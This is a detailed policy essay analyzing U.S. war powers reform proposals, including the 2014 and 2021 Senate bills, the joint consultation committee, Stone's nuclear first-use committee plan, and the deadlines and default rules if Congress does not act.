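Ros-Lehtinen had this sort of maneuver in mind when she raised "the ingenuity of the executive branch" at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing. She asked why such general exceptions would cause fewer disputes than the 1973 law had, and Christopher's first attempt to explain the override did not persuade her. Smith thought a president could fit almost anything into the exceptions. He said the country had gone into Iraq on grounds like preventing imminent attacks and punishing terrorists, and he wanted to allow exceptions only in extreme cases.

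Hamilton told Ros-Lehtinen that the exceptions were precise and limited, but then admitted to Smith that he did not know whether the Commission had got the language exactly right. In the Senate he argued that nobody can define every possible engagement in advance, and that the obligation to consult matters more than the definitions. In a written answer to Feingold, Christopher acknowledged that a cynic might expect presidents to deliberately underestimate the length of an operation. But he said that any war powers statute "must, at some level, assume the good faith of the parties involved", and that Congress would also have political means of responding.

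No wording will stop a president who has decided to break the law, so Christopher is partly right. But presidents have mostly avoided the 1973 law because their lawyers gave an undefined word a narrow meaning. A clearer definition can help with that problem, whereas assuming good faith can't, since the lawyers may well have believed their reading. The Commission must have seen this, since it wrote section 4(B).

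The 2021 bill also has weak points. A president who wanted to avoid Congress could hardly deny that a missile is lethal, but he could exploit the bill's less definite terms. He could estimate the chance of fighting at 45 percent. His lawyers could conclude that arming and advising a foreign army did not make the United States a party to its war, or that a threat was immediate enough for the self-defense exception. In both bills, the terms that depend on a president's expectations or intentions are the easiest to abuse, because Congress cannot observe them.

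### Does the 2021 bill cover too much?

A critic could also object that the 2021 bill covers minor and defensive acts that nobody would call a war. Under its definition, one rocket fired at an American base creates hostilities, even if it hits nothing. If the guards shoot back, that counts as introducing forces. If a warship shoots down a drone and sails on, though, the consequences are light, because the president can report the incident and certify that it is over.

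A garrison that a local militia shells every few weeks is a harder case. To avoid asking for authorization, the president must certify that he has withdrawn the forces "from the situation that triggered this requirement" and does not intend to reintroduce them. But the troops are stationed there and will defend themselves the next time they are shelled. On a strict reading, the president would need an act of Congress to keep them in place, and the timing of the militia's attacks would determine when his 20 days began. A more sensible reading is that "the situation" means the exchange of fire and not the posting, but the bill does not specify which. Its supporters could also argue that some wars start with regular attacks on a garrison, and that Congress should vote before these attacks lead to one.

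A clearer flaw is that the president might not be able to rescue hostages without alerting their captors. If a group has held Americans for months, there may be no sudden attack to repel and no immediate threat of one. The president would have to persuade Congress to pass a law naming the group before sending a rescue team, and that would warn the captors. The 2014 bill handles this better by exempting rescues outright.

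Lugar asked in 2009 whether every military movement that might lead to some use of force should require consultation. He was thinking of small operations such as the then-recent rescue from Somali pirates. Congress could reasonably say yes if the duty is only to talk to a few congressional leaders, because even a broad trigger would then put little burden on the president, but it could not reasonably pass a statute each time. Yet the 2021 bill combines the broadest trigger with the heaviest duty, prior authorization by law, while the 2014 bill has a narrow trigger for a much lighter duty. A single law could instead use both triggers, requiring consultation whenever American forces use lethal force and a vote once the fighting has lasted a week.

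## Choosing who is consulted and what power they have

A president who must consult has to know whom to call. Only the Commission's draft and the 2014 bill give him a fixed group, a joint committee of 20 members. They could question and advise him but not stop him.

### The 20 members

The U.S. Senate's 2014 bill assigns the consultation committee's seats by post. Four go to party leaders: the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the minority leaders of both chambers. The other 16 go to the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the four committees in each chamber that handle foreign affairs, armed services, intelligence and appropriations.

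Every majority-party member on the list has a minority-party counterpart from the same chamber. If independents count with the party they sit with, the joint committee would therefore have ten members from each side whoever won the last election, and a president could not fill it with allies.

At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, David Scott, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether the president would have any say in who was chosen. Christopher said no, explaining that the list would be fixed by law because presidents had tended, "naturally enough", to consult people they expected to agree with them. He also thought the list would help a president, who would no longer have to guess whom to call.

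Any fixed list leaves someone out. Chris Smith, a former chair of the Veterans' Affairs Committee, which he thought of as the "consequences committee", asked whether its leaders should have seats. Christopher answered that the Commission wanted a fairly small group but that Congress could add them. The 2014 bill also gives ordinary members no seats, whereas Berman's 1988 resolution would have let a party caucus send someone who doubted a war that its leaders supported.

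### Who runs the committee, and what the minority can do

The Senate majority leader would chair the committee in odd-numbered Congresses and the Speaker in even-numbered ones, with the other as vice chair. Switching every two years keeps either chamber from dominating, but it does not guarantee the minority party a post. In 2014, when a Democrat led the Senate and a Republican led the House, the parties would have shared the two posts. After the 2024 election, Republicans would have held both under a Republican president.

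The same two people "may jointly appoint" a permanent, bipartisan staff, but are not required to. Although "bipartisan" presumably means they must hire from both parties, the minority leaders would have no say in the hiring, even of their own party's aides.

Christopher called the staff an innovation that Congress should welcome, and he had a point, because without them 20 busy members would hear the administration's case with nobody working for them as a group to check it. But the 2014 bill gives the staff less than the National War Powers Commission seemed to promise. The Commission described aides with access to the intelligence "necessary to conduct its work", while the bill gives them access to relevant information "considered by the Committee" and gives the committee no power to demand documents. On a strict reading, if an administration withheld a doubtful intelligence assessment from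 the members, their staff wouldn't see it either.

Minority members would be present, because the president has to consult the whole committee and send it a written report. They could do little else on their own, since the bill does not let them call a meeting or hire an aide. The bill requires the chair and vice chair to introduce the resolution of approval that leads to the compulsory vote, and nobody else may introduce it. Once it is introduced, any member of either chamber can eventually move to bring it to the floor. If the chair and vice chair fail to introduce it, other members could still introduce an ordinary bill, but it would get no expedited treatment.

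In 1971 Representative Frank Horton of New York proposed a plan that gave dissenters more power. It called for a joint committee of 24, which the president would have had to convene within 24 hours of any hostilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), one-third of either chamber, which almost any minority party can muster, could have forced a bill to end the fighting onto that chamber's floor within a day, with a vote in the other chamber a day later. A determined minority could have forced votes throughout a popular war, but the 2014 bill errs much further by giving dissenters too little power.

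### How large should the group be?

Twenty members is near the top of the range drafters have considered. The U.S. Senate's 1988 proposal had two tiers, with six leaders in one and 18 members in all. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Aim to Alter War Powers Act* reported that Robert Byrd, the proposal's chief sponsor, complained that presidents had "not consulted adequately" before risking hostilities. The Commission's list is close to that group of 18, but it drops the House majority leader and the Senate's president pro tempore and adds the four senior members of the appropriations committees, who would have to write the bills to fund a war.

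The usual argument for consulting a smaller group is secrecy. Lugar told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the White House summoned him and other leaders at 4 p.m. on April 14, 1986. American bombers had left Britain for Libya two hours earlier and were due to strike at about 7 p.m. The leaders learned of the secret raid in advance and it went ahead, but they had little opportunity to tell anyone because the meeting lasted two and a half hours.

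The intelligence committees are better evidence that members of Congress can keep secrets. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, told a 1985 conference that these committees had shown they could handle the most sensitive information. Eight of the joint committee's 20 members make up the Gang of Eight, the leaders whom presidents may already tell about the most sensitive covert actions. The other 12 lead committees that routinely handle classified material. Still, a president can postpone consultation under the 2014 bill by citing secrecy, and each extra member makes that claim a little easier to defend.

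A very small group would lack expertise, because party leaders manage legislation on every subject and few can judge a military plan at short notice. Frye recalled that President Kennedy told congressional leaders about the 1962 naval blockade of Cuba only moments before announcing it, and met strong protest. Kennedy later said that the leaders had had little chance to weigh the options, and that with more time and information they would have agreed with his advisers.

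The story supports a committee with regular briefings and a staff. It could also suggest that leaders who spend enough time with a president's advisers come to think like them. When a questioner raised the danger of groupthink, Frye replied that members of Congress at least answer to other people and do not serve at the president's pleasure. Christopher argued similarly in 2009 that presidents benefit from hearing people who do not work for them.

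The two-tier design was a reasonable compromise, since a president could talk freely to six people and bring in the specialists when necessary. Its weakness is that four of the six would have decided when the president had to consult the specialists. With a single group of 20, the specialists hear the plan at the same time as the leaders.

### Can 20 members stand in for Congress?

Ron Paul objected to any designated group, whatever its size. "The responsibility for war is the Congress, not a select group," he told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He imagined a president who starts a war and gets the joint committee's agreement a week later, so that the rest of Congress votes only after 30 days. He thought this would move power to the president and a few members of Congress.

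Baker replied, as he usually did, that presidents already act alone. He added that the joint committee would not replace a vote of the full Congress, since every member would have "not only a right to vote but a duty to vote".

Baker is right about the law, because nothing in the 2014 bill treats the agreement of the 20 committee members as authorization. But Paul's complaint about the order of events still holds. The committee would normally hear about a war while the president could still call it off, whereas the other 515 members of Congress would vote once troops were fighting, and perhaps after their own leaders had privately endorsed the operation.

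The 2014 bill makes this worse in a way that neither man discussed. The president's report on the reasons for the conflict, its aims and its likely length is classified and goes to the joint committee. All of Congress then votes on a resolution approving the conflict "covered in the report". The bill neither forbids nor requires the committee's 20 members to share the report with the colleagues who have to vote. A drafter could answer much of Paul's objection by requiring the president to give every member of Congress a version of the report before the vote.

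### Why the committee can only advise

The 2014 bill has no procedure for the joint committee to vote. A president could hear objections from all 20 members, order the attack the same evening and still comply with the law.

Requiring the committee's consent would not be a valid remedy, because a committee cannot make law. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that one whole chamber cannot bind the executive by its own vote, and 20 members have an even weaker claim to do so. For the same reason, the committee could not authorize a war that the president would otherwise have no right to fight. A consent requirement would otherwise have ensured support from both parties, since each has ten members and a majority is 11.

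### Stone's plan for nuclear weapons

Jeremy Stone tried to give a small committee that kind of power anyway. He directed the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbies on science and security. *Common Ground* (Stone, 1984) dealt only with whether the United States should be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war. At the time, American plans for defending Western Europe relied on a threat to use them first if Soviet forces were winning.

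In the early 1970s the Senate rejected, by 68 votes to 10, an amendment that would have required the whole Congress to authorize the first use of nuclear weapons. Stone's alternative was a committee of about a dozen members. A 1975 Federation draft listed 14: four party leaders, and the chair and ranking member of each of five committees. The president would need the agreement of a majority of the 14 to use nuclear weapons, unless someone else had already used them. Congress could lift this restriction by explicitly saying so in a declaration of war.

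The committee could meet in secret, and it could accept or refuse a president's request but not propose a strike itself. Before passing on an order, the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm with the secretary of state that the committee had approved it. Stone compared this to a two-key system. An exhausted or unstable president could not start a nuclear war alone, because other senior officials would have to break the law with him.

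Stone's proposal excluded decisions that a president might have to make within minutes. The president could still retaliate against a nuclear attack, respond to missiles already on their way, or try to forestall an attack that he believed was imminent. In other cases, Stone argued, there was time to ask the committee, because a conventional war would not be lost in minutes and commanders would need hours to release the nuclear weapons based in Europe. The United States was also obliged to use the time available to consult its 15 NATO allies. Frye found it ironic that the president had firmer arrangements for consulting foreign governments about nuclear escalation than for consulting Congress.

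Stone's most persuasive point is about time. He asked how long each step would take instead of assuming that a grave military decision must be too urgent for Congress. He found that the executive had already planned to spend hours or days talking to other people.

The plan drew criticism from both the Defense Department and opponents of nuclear weapons. The department's general counsel wrote that another procedural requirement would probably weaken deterrence. Stone answered that the Soviet Union could not count on a committee that met in secret to refuse, and that announcing the committee's approval could serve as a warning. Some opponents of nuclear weapons feared that a committee would make first use look legitimate. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First* rejected leaving the decision to either the president or a committee: "A solitary person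 or a small committee cannot put the entire nation at risk". In 2009, Paul made much the same argument about a committee with far less power.

### Would the plan have been constitutional?

In November 1985 the Federation and a lawyers' group brought constitutional lawyers to Warrenton, Virginia, to debate Stone's plan. The constitutional lawyers disagreed, but more of them supported it than the organizers had expected.

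Allan Ides of Loyola Law School described the plan as a ban on first use combined with a power to lift the ban. He argued that since Congress could have refused to build nuclear weapons at all, it could also supply them on conditions. The committee would not be commanding troops, because its approval would only leave the president free to decide. Ides admitted that both chambers should normally act, but he thought the need for speed and secrecy justified a narrow exception under the constitutional clause that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers.

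William Banks of Syracuse University thought one of *Chadha*'s two requirements, presentment to the president, was easy to satisfy, because the president would make the request and could decline to use the permission. He found the other, the two-chamber rule, harder. He argued that the rule exists to stop the legislature from becoming too powerful, whereas on war the framers feared the executive. Banks developed the case for the committee in a law journal article, *First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986).

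Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House, argued that *Chadha* did not apply to war powers. The decision concerned domestic powers that Congress delegates under set standards and that courts review. Congress seldom sets such standards for war powers, and judges usually refuse to hear disputes about those powers.

Stephen Carter of Yale accepted that Congress could ban first use, but said that 14 members "simply are not the Congress of the United States". He also doubted that a crisis too fast for Congress would leave time for a committee. Robert Turner of the University of Virginia argued that the test under *Chadha* was whether the committee's vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, whether or not anyone called its power a veto. Turner said that Banks's reasoning would let Congress give the same power to the head of the Veterans of Foreign Wars.

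John Norton Moore, also of the University of Virginia, thought the plan would put legislators in the military chain of command. He described a president who believes the law is unconstitutional and fires one nuclear weapon after the committee has refused consent. The committee's members then demand his impeachment while the Soviet Union is deciding how to respond.

Moore's scenario is alarming, but it could also happen under an outright ban, so it is not a particular objection to a committee. Turner's argument is harder to answer. However Ides describes the committee's vote, it would decide whether the president could lawfully fire, and *Chadha* requires legislation for that kind of change. Stone replied that the Court had assumed Congress would have time for its ordinary procedures. Congress has never enacted Stone's plan, and no court has tested that reply. Tiefer may be right that judges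 would treat war differently, but the Court knew that its rule would make government slow and clumsy, and applied it anyway. A drafter who gave the joint committee a binding veto would be relying on an exception that no court has recognized.

Congress has safer options. It can pass an ordinary law in advance that sets the conditions for using a weapon, as Carter suggested, and leave no decision to a committee. It can also give a committee some power over Congress's agenda. Byrd's 1988 proposal, for example, would have let its group introduce a resolution under expedited procedures. Such a power raises no problem under *Chadha*, because both chambers would still vote on the resolution and it would still go to the president.

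The 2014 bill could give the joint committee the same right from the first day of a conflict, instead of making it wait up to 30 days for the chair and vice chair to act. The drafter would have to choose how many signatures to require. Eleven would guarantee some support from each party, while ten would let the party opposing the president force a vote on its own.

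## Writing the duty to consult

Besides naming the people a president must consult, a drafter must decide when he has to consult them and what he has to tell them. The War Powers Resolution doesn't define consultation. The Center for a New American Security's *War Powers* (2020) found that presidents had mostly treated the duty to consult as a duty to notify, often after fighting had begun. Christopher told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the National War Powers Commission meant consultation to be "a timely exchange of views, not just notification". The 2014 bill is meant to secure that exchange through meetings and classified reports, while the 2021 bill relies on written reports that any member of Congress can read.

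### From peacetime meetings to the yearly report

Under the U.S. Senate's 2014 bill, the duty to consult begins before any crisis. The president "shall consult regularly" with the joint committee on significant matters of foreign policy and national security. The Commission's draft only encouraged regular consultation. Hamilton told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that you probably can't impose consultation on someone who doesn't want it, but he hoped regular meetings would build a working relationship.

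Lugar explained to the Senate committee why such meetings might matter. In the summer of 2002, statements by Vice President Cheney and others made him think the country might be at war with Iraq before Congress returned in the fall. President Bush then reassured a group of leaders that he was going to the United Nations. Later, Lugar heard rumors that an invasion would have to come in the spring, before the weather got too hot, but he had no committee in which to ask the president whether they were true.

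CNAS argues that the executive is strongest when a war starts, so Congress may have more influence over the steps that lead up to it, such as arms deliveries and training missions. But several committees share oversight of those steps and have little reason to exchange information. Regular meetings of the joint committee would at least bring together the heads of the main oversight committees.

The Commission's members disagreed somewhat about how much these meetings should cover. Christopher expected the joint committee to become the major forum for questions of war and peace, whereas Hamilton told Kerry that its sole purpose was to consult about going to war. The 2014 bill is closer to Christopher's broader view, but it doesn't define "regularly" or specify whether the president must attend in person. A president who sent an aide twice a year could claim to have complied. Requiring a meeting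 every three months would leave less room for argument.

Before ordering forces into a significant armed conflict, the president must consult the joint committee, with "sufficient time for the exchange of views regarding whether to engage", and give it a classified report on the circumstances, objectives, and estimated scope and duration of the conflict. Because the consultation must address "whether" to engage, the president can't satisfy the duty by discussing how to carry out a decision he has already made.

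The president's report could contain little detail. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to state his legal authority, but the 2014 bill drops that requirement and doesn't expressly require him to name the country involved. In 2009, Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, asked the Commission's witnesses whether a president would have to say where he was sending forces. Hamilton replied that the draft referred to scope and duration, and that "scope" might cover the location.

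During a conflict, the president must consult the joint committee at least every two months, so a seven-week war could end before the first of these consultations was due. The classified report due each April covers significant armed conflicts as well as the excluded operations. It could help the committee notice a pattern of small operations but would come too late to affect most of them.

### Written reports in the 2021 bill

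The war powers title of the U.S. Senate's 2021 bill never uses the word "consult", although the summary from Murphy's office describes a duty to consult. The title requires a written "hostilities report" and an authorization before the fighting starts, with an exception for self-defense.

| | 2014 bill | 2021 bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the report** | The joint committee | Six committees, and any member who asks |
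| **Form** | Classified | Unclassified, with a classified annex only where national security requires one |
| **First report** | Before the deployment, or within three days of the start in a secret or urgent case | Before the operation, or within seven days in self-defense, after a first notice within 48 hours |
| **While fighting continues** | A meeting at least every two months | A new report at least every 30 days, and after any material change |
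| **Legal authority** | Not required | Required |
| **Country and enemy** | Not expressly required | Required |
| **Cost and risk to Americans** | Not required | Required |
| **Goals** | Objectives | Objectives that would show the mission is complete |

The 2021 bill's reports would be more useful to most members of Congress, who have to vote on a war but would not sit on the joint committee. Agencies could not restrict the sharing of the unclassified part, so members could discuss it in public and compare each month's estimate with the last. A president who predicted a three-week campaign would have to explain in writing why it was still going on after three months.

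Members of Congress can't question a report. Officials can draft it to reveal as little as possible, and a member who notices a gap has to hope that someone will fill it. A private meeting is better for asking what the president would do if the first strike failed, or which advisers disagreed with him. A single law could require both a private meeting before the decision and public reports afterward.

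### Three days for secrecy or an emergency

Under the 2014 bill, the president can postpone both the meeting and the report if he "determines that the need for secrecy or other emergency circumstances" rule them out. He then has three calendar days from the beginning of the conflict to complete both. He makes this determination himself and doesn't have to explain it.

According to *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 3*, a collection of House precedents, the negotiators who wrote the final text of the 1973 War Powers Resolution already intended presidents to consult even when they could not do so in advance. The 2014 bill improves on that by setting a deadline for late consultation. But under the bill, the written report could come later than the 48 hours the Resolution allows. If a war began just after midnight on a Monday, the president could arguably wait until the end of Thursday to report,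 almost four days later.

Chris Smith told the House committee that a president might treat everything as secret. Baker replied that a president acting in bad faith could keep Congress in the dark "for 3 days but no more than that". Corker worried even about presidents who acted in good faith. He told the Senate hearing that presidents would often consult after three days, when the country was already "semiengaged", because the safety of troops is always at stake. Baker agreed. Fisher objected that by then the president would have made a substantial military commitment on his own.

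Some exception is necessary, because a president can't convene 20 people while missiles are on their way. But the 2014 bill mistakenly treats secrecy and emergencies alike. An emergency may leave no time to talk, whereas secrecy is a reason to consult only a small group, which is why the joint committee exists. The case for secrecy is also weaker once the first bombs have fallen and the enemy knows about the attack. A better clause would let the president give shorter notice to protect secrecy, but still require that notice before the attack. In a true emergency, it could require the president to consult within 24 hours and explain the delay in writing.

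### Testing consultation on the 1986 Libya raid

A drafter can judge whether a meeting was real consultation by asking who was told about the plan, how long before it could no longer be stopped, what information they got, and whether an objection could have changed anything. Lugar's account of the American raid on Libya on April 14, 1986, is detailed enough to try these questions on.

Lugar recalled that President Reagan invited leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the foreign relations, armed services and intelligence committees. Lugar said this group looked very much like the proposed joint committee.

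The timing was much worse. When the meeting began at 4 p.m., the aircraft had been flying for two hours and were due to drop their bombs in three more. According to Lugar, the leaders had even that much time only because some European countries had made it difficult to fly over their territory, which lengthened the flight.

The leaders received what Lugar called a full briefing, and they questioned Reagan and his national security officials in detail. But they could not check what they heard with their own staff or anyone else outside the administration.

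The hardest part to judge is whether an objection could have mattered. Lugar considered the meeting acceptable consultation, given the need for secrecy and because the planes might have turned around if Reagan had met strong opposition. Some commentators thought it fell well short. Berman complained more generally in 2009 that calls to Congress had sometimes come "while things were in the air".

The commentators have the better argument. Reagan could have recalled the bombers, so the meeting was more than a courtesy. But persuading a president to reverse an order is harder than persuading him not to give it, and a recall would have had drawbacks. Lugar remembered that anxiety or differences of opinion kept the conversation going for two and a half hours, but Reagan let the raid proceed. If Reagan had called the same people in at noon, they could have discussed whether to launch the raid at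 all, and they would have known the secret for only four more hours.

Reagan talked to congressional leaders before the attack on Libya, even though secrecy was critical. The attack is therefore evidence against a delay as long as three days, although Baker told Kerry it was a good example of when a president would need the three-day exception. Under that exception, Reagan could have waited until April 17 to consult them. Lugar also recognized that the seven-day rule probably would not have applied to such a short operation, in which case the Commission's draft would not have required any consultation.

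### The record of the Gang of Eight

Under the Gang of Eight arrangement, the executive shares secrets with only a few congressional leaders. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013) traces its legal basis to legislation from 1980. The law lets a president limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight members of Congress if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital national interests. The rules on notifying Congress of covert action are now in section 3093 of Title 50 of the United States Code (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

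After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration briefed this group on warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency. Fisher reports that the leaders depended on executive officials to decide what to share, and were told not to take notes or consult their colleagues. He adds that saying no is difficult in a closed meeting when officials hint at imminent threats. Under those conditions, even a skeptical member would have struggled to judge whether a program was legal or necessary.

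The administration may not have been entitled to restrict the briefings. The newsletter Secrecy News reported that Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, addressed the question with the Senate Intelligence Committee before he was confirmed. Blair said that neither the surveillance program nor the CIA's detention and interrogation program was a covert action, so the limited procedure should not have applied to either. The newsletter noted that his answer appeared to conflict with a statement about the CIA program by Michael Hayden, a former CIA director. If Blair was right, officials used a narrow exception for programs they should have brought to the full intelligence committees.

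In a written question after the 2009 Senate hearing, Feingold asked Hamilton whether the Gang of Eight briefings on wiretapping and interrogation had ensured adequate oversight and, if not, whether it was wise to extend a similar structure to the power to go to war. Hamilton declined to judge the briefings, saying that the Commission had "gone out of its way not to call balls and strikes", particularly on recent events. He answered that the joint committee would be larger, with 20 leaders, and that the whole Congress would have to vote on any significant armed conflict.

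The vote is a real difference from the Gang of Eight's procedure, which did not lead to one. The size of the group matters less, because officials could forbid 20 people to take notes as easily as eight, and Hamilton did not address that problem. A staff would help, if the joint committee's leaders hired one, but the 2014 bill gives members no right to keep notes in a secure room, bring a cleared aide to a meeting or talk to colleagues on their own committees. A drafter who had studied the surveillance briefings would add all three rights.

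### Would a meeting replace a vote?

According to the Commission's report, quoted in *A Functional Distribution of War Powers* (Fleischman, 2010), a president "need not obtain the consent of Congress" for a deployment, "but consultation is required". Fleischman thought this arrangement would not effectively empower Congress. A more serious worry is that it would weaken Congress, because presidents who could point to a formal meeting might stop asking for votes.

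Berman and Feingold both raised this worry in 2009, and Baker answered that presidents seek votes for political support. He told Berman that more intensive consultation would encourage them to do so.

Feingold was thinking of the months before the Iraq war, when he was not on the Intelligence Committee. Because the Senate was going to vote, he could visit a secure room and hear directly from CIA officials. They sounded "rather tepid" about the arguments the president was making in public, and Feingold said on the Senate floor that he did not believe those arguments. He feared that under the Commission's draft, a senator in his position would not get such a briefing before a war.

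Hamilton replied that the draft would bring more members into discussions of the most sensitive intelligence. Kerry pointed out that no law had required Feingold's briefing either, and that the committees had arranged it themselves and could do so again. He was right about the law, but in 2002 a coming vote gave the committees a reason to arrange briefings. When Baker mentioned the compulsory vote within 30 days, Feingold said that a vote 30 days into the Iraq war would have been "not too helpful". Baker conceded this, but said that both Presidents Bush had asked Congress first.

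Don Wolfensberger, a former congressional staffer, went further in the Wilson Center's *War Powers Proposal Gives the President Even More Authority*. He predicted that no future president would ask for a declaration of war or a binding authorization when he could get a nonbinding resolution of approval. The 2014 bill partly addresses this by making the resolution of approval a joint resolution, which becomes law. But a president would still have a reason to wait until troops are fighting, when members find it harder to vote against a war.

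Baker's argument works when a president expects to win the vote. Its limits showed in 1999, when President Clinton continued the air war against Yugoslavia although the House had not authorized it. A president who expects to lose gains no political support by asking for a vote. A private meeting with 20 leaders would be more useful to him, because he could then say he had consulted Congress as the law required.

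In Baker's defense, presidents can avoid a vote without a joint committee, as Obama did in Libya and Trump did in Iran. The committee would probably have only a modest effect, greatest on a president who was undecided about whether to go to Congress. A drafter could reduce that effect further by stating in the law that consultation does not authorize anything. The War Powers Resolution already does this for military funding, which does not count as authorization unless Congress says so. The 2014 bill has no such provision for the joint committee.

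### The penalty for not consulting

In 2009, Kerry asked whether the duty to consult depended on the president's good faith or whether there was "any kind of guillotine". Baker said it depended to some extent on good faith, from Congress as well as the president. At the House hearing, Russ Carnahan, a Missouri Democrat, asked what would happen if a president did not consult within three days of an emergency. Baker said the sanction was "diminished political support" for the operation. He thought a president who ignored such a plain law would suffer substantial political damage.

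The courts would probably not add to that penalty. Donald Payne, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether judges would be more willing to hear a lawsuit under the new act than under the old one. Baker doubted it, although he thought the violation would be clearer. Hamilton said the lawyers who advised the Commission all expected the courts to stay out.

A political penalty works only if people can see the violation, and in this respect the 2014 bill improves on the 1973 law. If a president skipped the meeting, 20 named people would know, and half of them would normally belong to the other party. They would find it much harder to show that he had met them too late or told them too little, because they could not describe a classified briefing in public and he could always reply that an exchange of views had taken place.

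The 2021 bill has no separate penalty for a late or incomplete report. But when a president needs Congress to authorize a war, its members can refuse to vote until he answers their questions. They have less leverage under the 2014 bill, because the operation can continue even if they are dissatisfied.

The 2014 bill may give a president a reason not to report. Its resolution of approval has fixed wording that refers to the president's report and leaves a blank for the date. If the president never submitted a report, the committee's leaders would have no date to fill in, and the president's supporters could argue that any resolution they introduced did not qualify for the expedited procedures. Presidents have already avoided starting the 1973 law's clock by choosing what to cite in their reports. The 2021 bill's resolution of disapproval avoids this problem because its blank is for a description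 of the conflict, which Congress can write without the president's help.

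## Setting the deadline and deciding what happens if Congress does nothing

Congress might neither approve nor forbid a war that a president has started, so a war powers law needs a default rule. Under the War Powers Resolution and the 2021 bill, an unauthorized war has to end by a deadline. Under the Commission's draft and the 2014 bill, it can continue until Congress passes a law against it, which would usually mean overriding a veto.

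### One war under three laws

In this example, a foreign navy fires on an American destroyer, and the president responds the same day (Day 0) by starting a bombing campaign that he expects to last for months. He meets every reporting deadline, and nobody disputes that each law covers the campaign. Under the 2021 bill, he can fairly claim that self-defense left no time to ask Congress first.

| | War Powers Resolution | 2014 bill | 2021 bill |
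|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 2** | Written report due | | First notice due |
| **Day 3** | | Late consultation and report due | |
| **Day 7** | | | Full report and request for authorization due |
| **Day 20** | | | Fighting must stop |
| **Day 30** | | Resolution of approval must be introduced | Last day of any extension for withdrawal |
| **Day 32** | Last day to introduce a fast-track authorization | | |
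| **Day 37** | | Committees lose control of the resolution | |
| **Day 62** | Fighting must stop | No deadline | |
| **Day 92** | Last day of any extension for withdrawal | | |

The 1973 resolution's deadline falls on day 62 because its 60 days run from the report, which is due on day 2. The U.S. Senate's 2021 bill counts its 20 days from the introduction of forces, so nobody would have to establish when a report was due. The president could extend that deadline by up to ten days, but only to withdraw the troops and only by certifying that their safety required it.

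If the President waited until day 7 to request authorization, Congress would have 13 days to pass it. That is enough time when members agree. By September 18, 2001, Congress had authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. But that law didn't limit how long or where force could be used, and the limits the 2021 bill requires would give members more to argue about.

The 1973 law allows much more time. It gives a committee until day 38 of this imaginary war to report an authorization. The first chamber votes by day 41 and the second by day 51, which leaves 11 days to settle any differences. Congress has never used the whole procedure, because it has usually moved faster under its ordinary rules. Critics have found the deadline too generous. Ron Paul told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the law had "legalized war for 90 days".

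### The 2014 bill does not guarantee a vote within 30 days

The National War Powers Commission promised that Congress would have to vote on a war within 30 days, and Christopher repeated the promise at both hearings in 2009. Under the U.S. Senate's 2014 bill, the vote could come later, because the joint committee's chair and vice chair have 30 days just to introduce a resolution of approval. The foreign affairs committee of each chamber then has seven days to report the resolution before it goes to the floor calendar anyway.

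After that, any member may move to take up the resolution. The bill's expedited procedures matter most in the Senate, where opponents can normally prevent a vote by refusing to end debate. Overcoming this tactic, called a filibuster, usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The bill prevents it by forbidding debate on the motion and limiting debate on the resolution to ten hours.

But the bill sets no deadline for making the motion, and a simple majority can vote it down. Members who didn't want to take a position on the war could keep refusing to consider the resolution.

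Their refusal would also block the next step, a resolution of disapproval. The bill expedites that resolution only if a member introduces it "after that House has voted against passage" of the resolution of approval. A chamber that declines to take up the approval resolution has not voted against it, so opponents of the war in that chamber could not get expedited treatment for a disapproval resolution.

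The Commission described a more open procedure, in which any member of Congress could propose disapproval if either chamber defeated the approval resolution, and Congress would have to vote within a set number of days. The 2014 bill sets no deadline for that vote. Under the bill, if the House rejected a war and the Senate never voted on it, senators could not introduce a fast-track disapproval of their own. The House could pass one and send it to the Senate, but the bill is unclear about whether the Senate would have to expedite it.

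The sequence also works badly when Congress changes its mind. Suppose both chambers approve a war in its second month and turn against it in its second year. Neither has voted down an approval resolution, so neither can use the fast track for disapproval. The same is true if Congress authorized the war in advance, because the bill doesn't require an approval resolution in that case. Any member could still introduce an ordinary bill to end the war, but 41 senators could block it.

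An existing law might already fill part of this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's fast track for joint resolutions removing forces comes from a State Department law that Congress passed after *Chadha*. The 2014 bill repeals the War Powers Resolution without mentioning that law, so the fast track would arguably survive. But it applies only to wars that Congress has not authorized, and the House has no equivalent.

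The vote could come even later if the president expected a short operation. If he thought the fighting would take five days, it would become a significant armed conflict only after a week, and his lawyers could count the 30 days from then. The committees could then hold the resolution until about day 45. A drafter who wants a vote by day 30 should set the earlier deadlines by counting back from that day, as the 1973 law does from its own deadline.

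### What Congress could approve

In 2008 Don Wolfensberger of the Wilson Center objected in Roll Call, a Capitol Hill newspaper, that the Commission's approval resolution would take away Congress's power to set conditions. Congress had negotiated limits on the use of force in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the president had signed them into law. A concurrent resolution is not law, so a president could ignore any limits it contained.

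The limits Congress puts on an authorization of force can matter. In 1991 it authorized force against Iraq only to enforce United Nations resolutions. In a written answer to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Christopher said this gave critics a strong argument that the president could not lawfully have gone on to depose the Iraqi government.

The 2014 bill solves only half of Wolfensberger's problem. Its joint resolution would have the force of law, but members could not amend the fixed wording, so they could only accept or reject the war as the president's classified report describes it. A member who supported bombing but opposed an invasion would have to write a separate bill, which would not be fast-tracked.

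### How few votes could keep a war going

The president could veto a resolution of disapproval. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the veto stands if 34 senators (about 6 percent of Congress) or 146 representatives support it.

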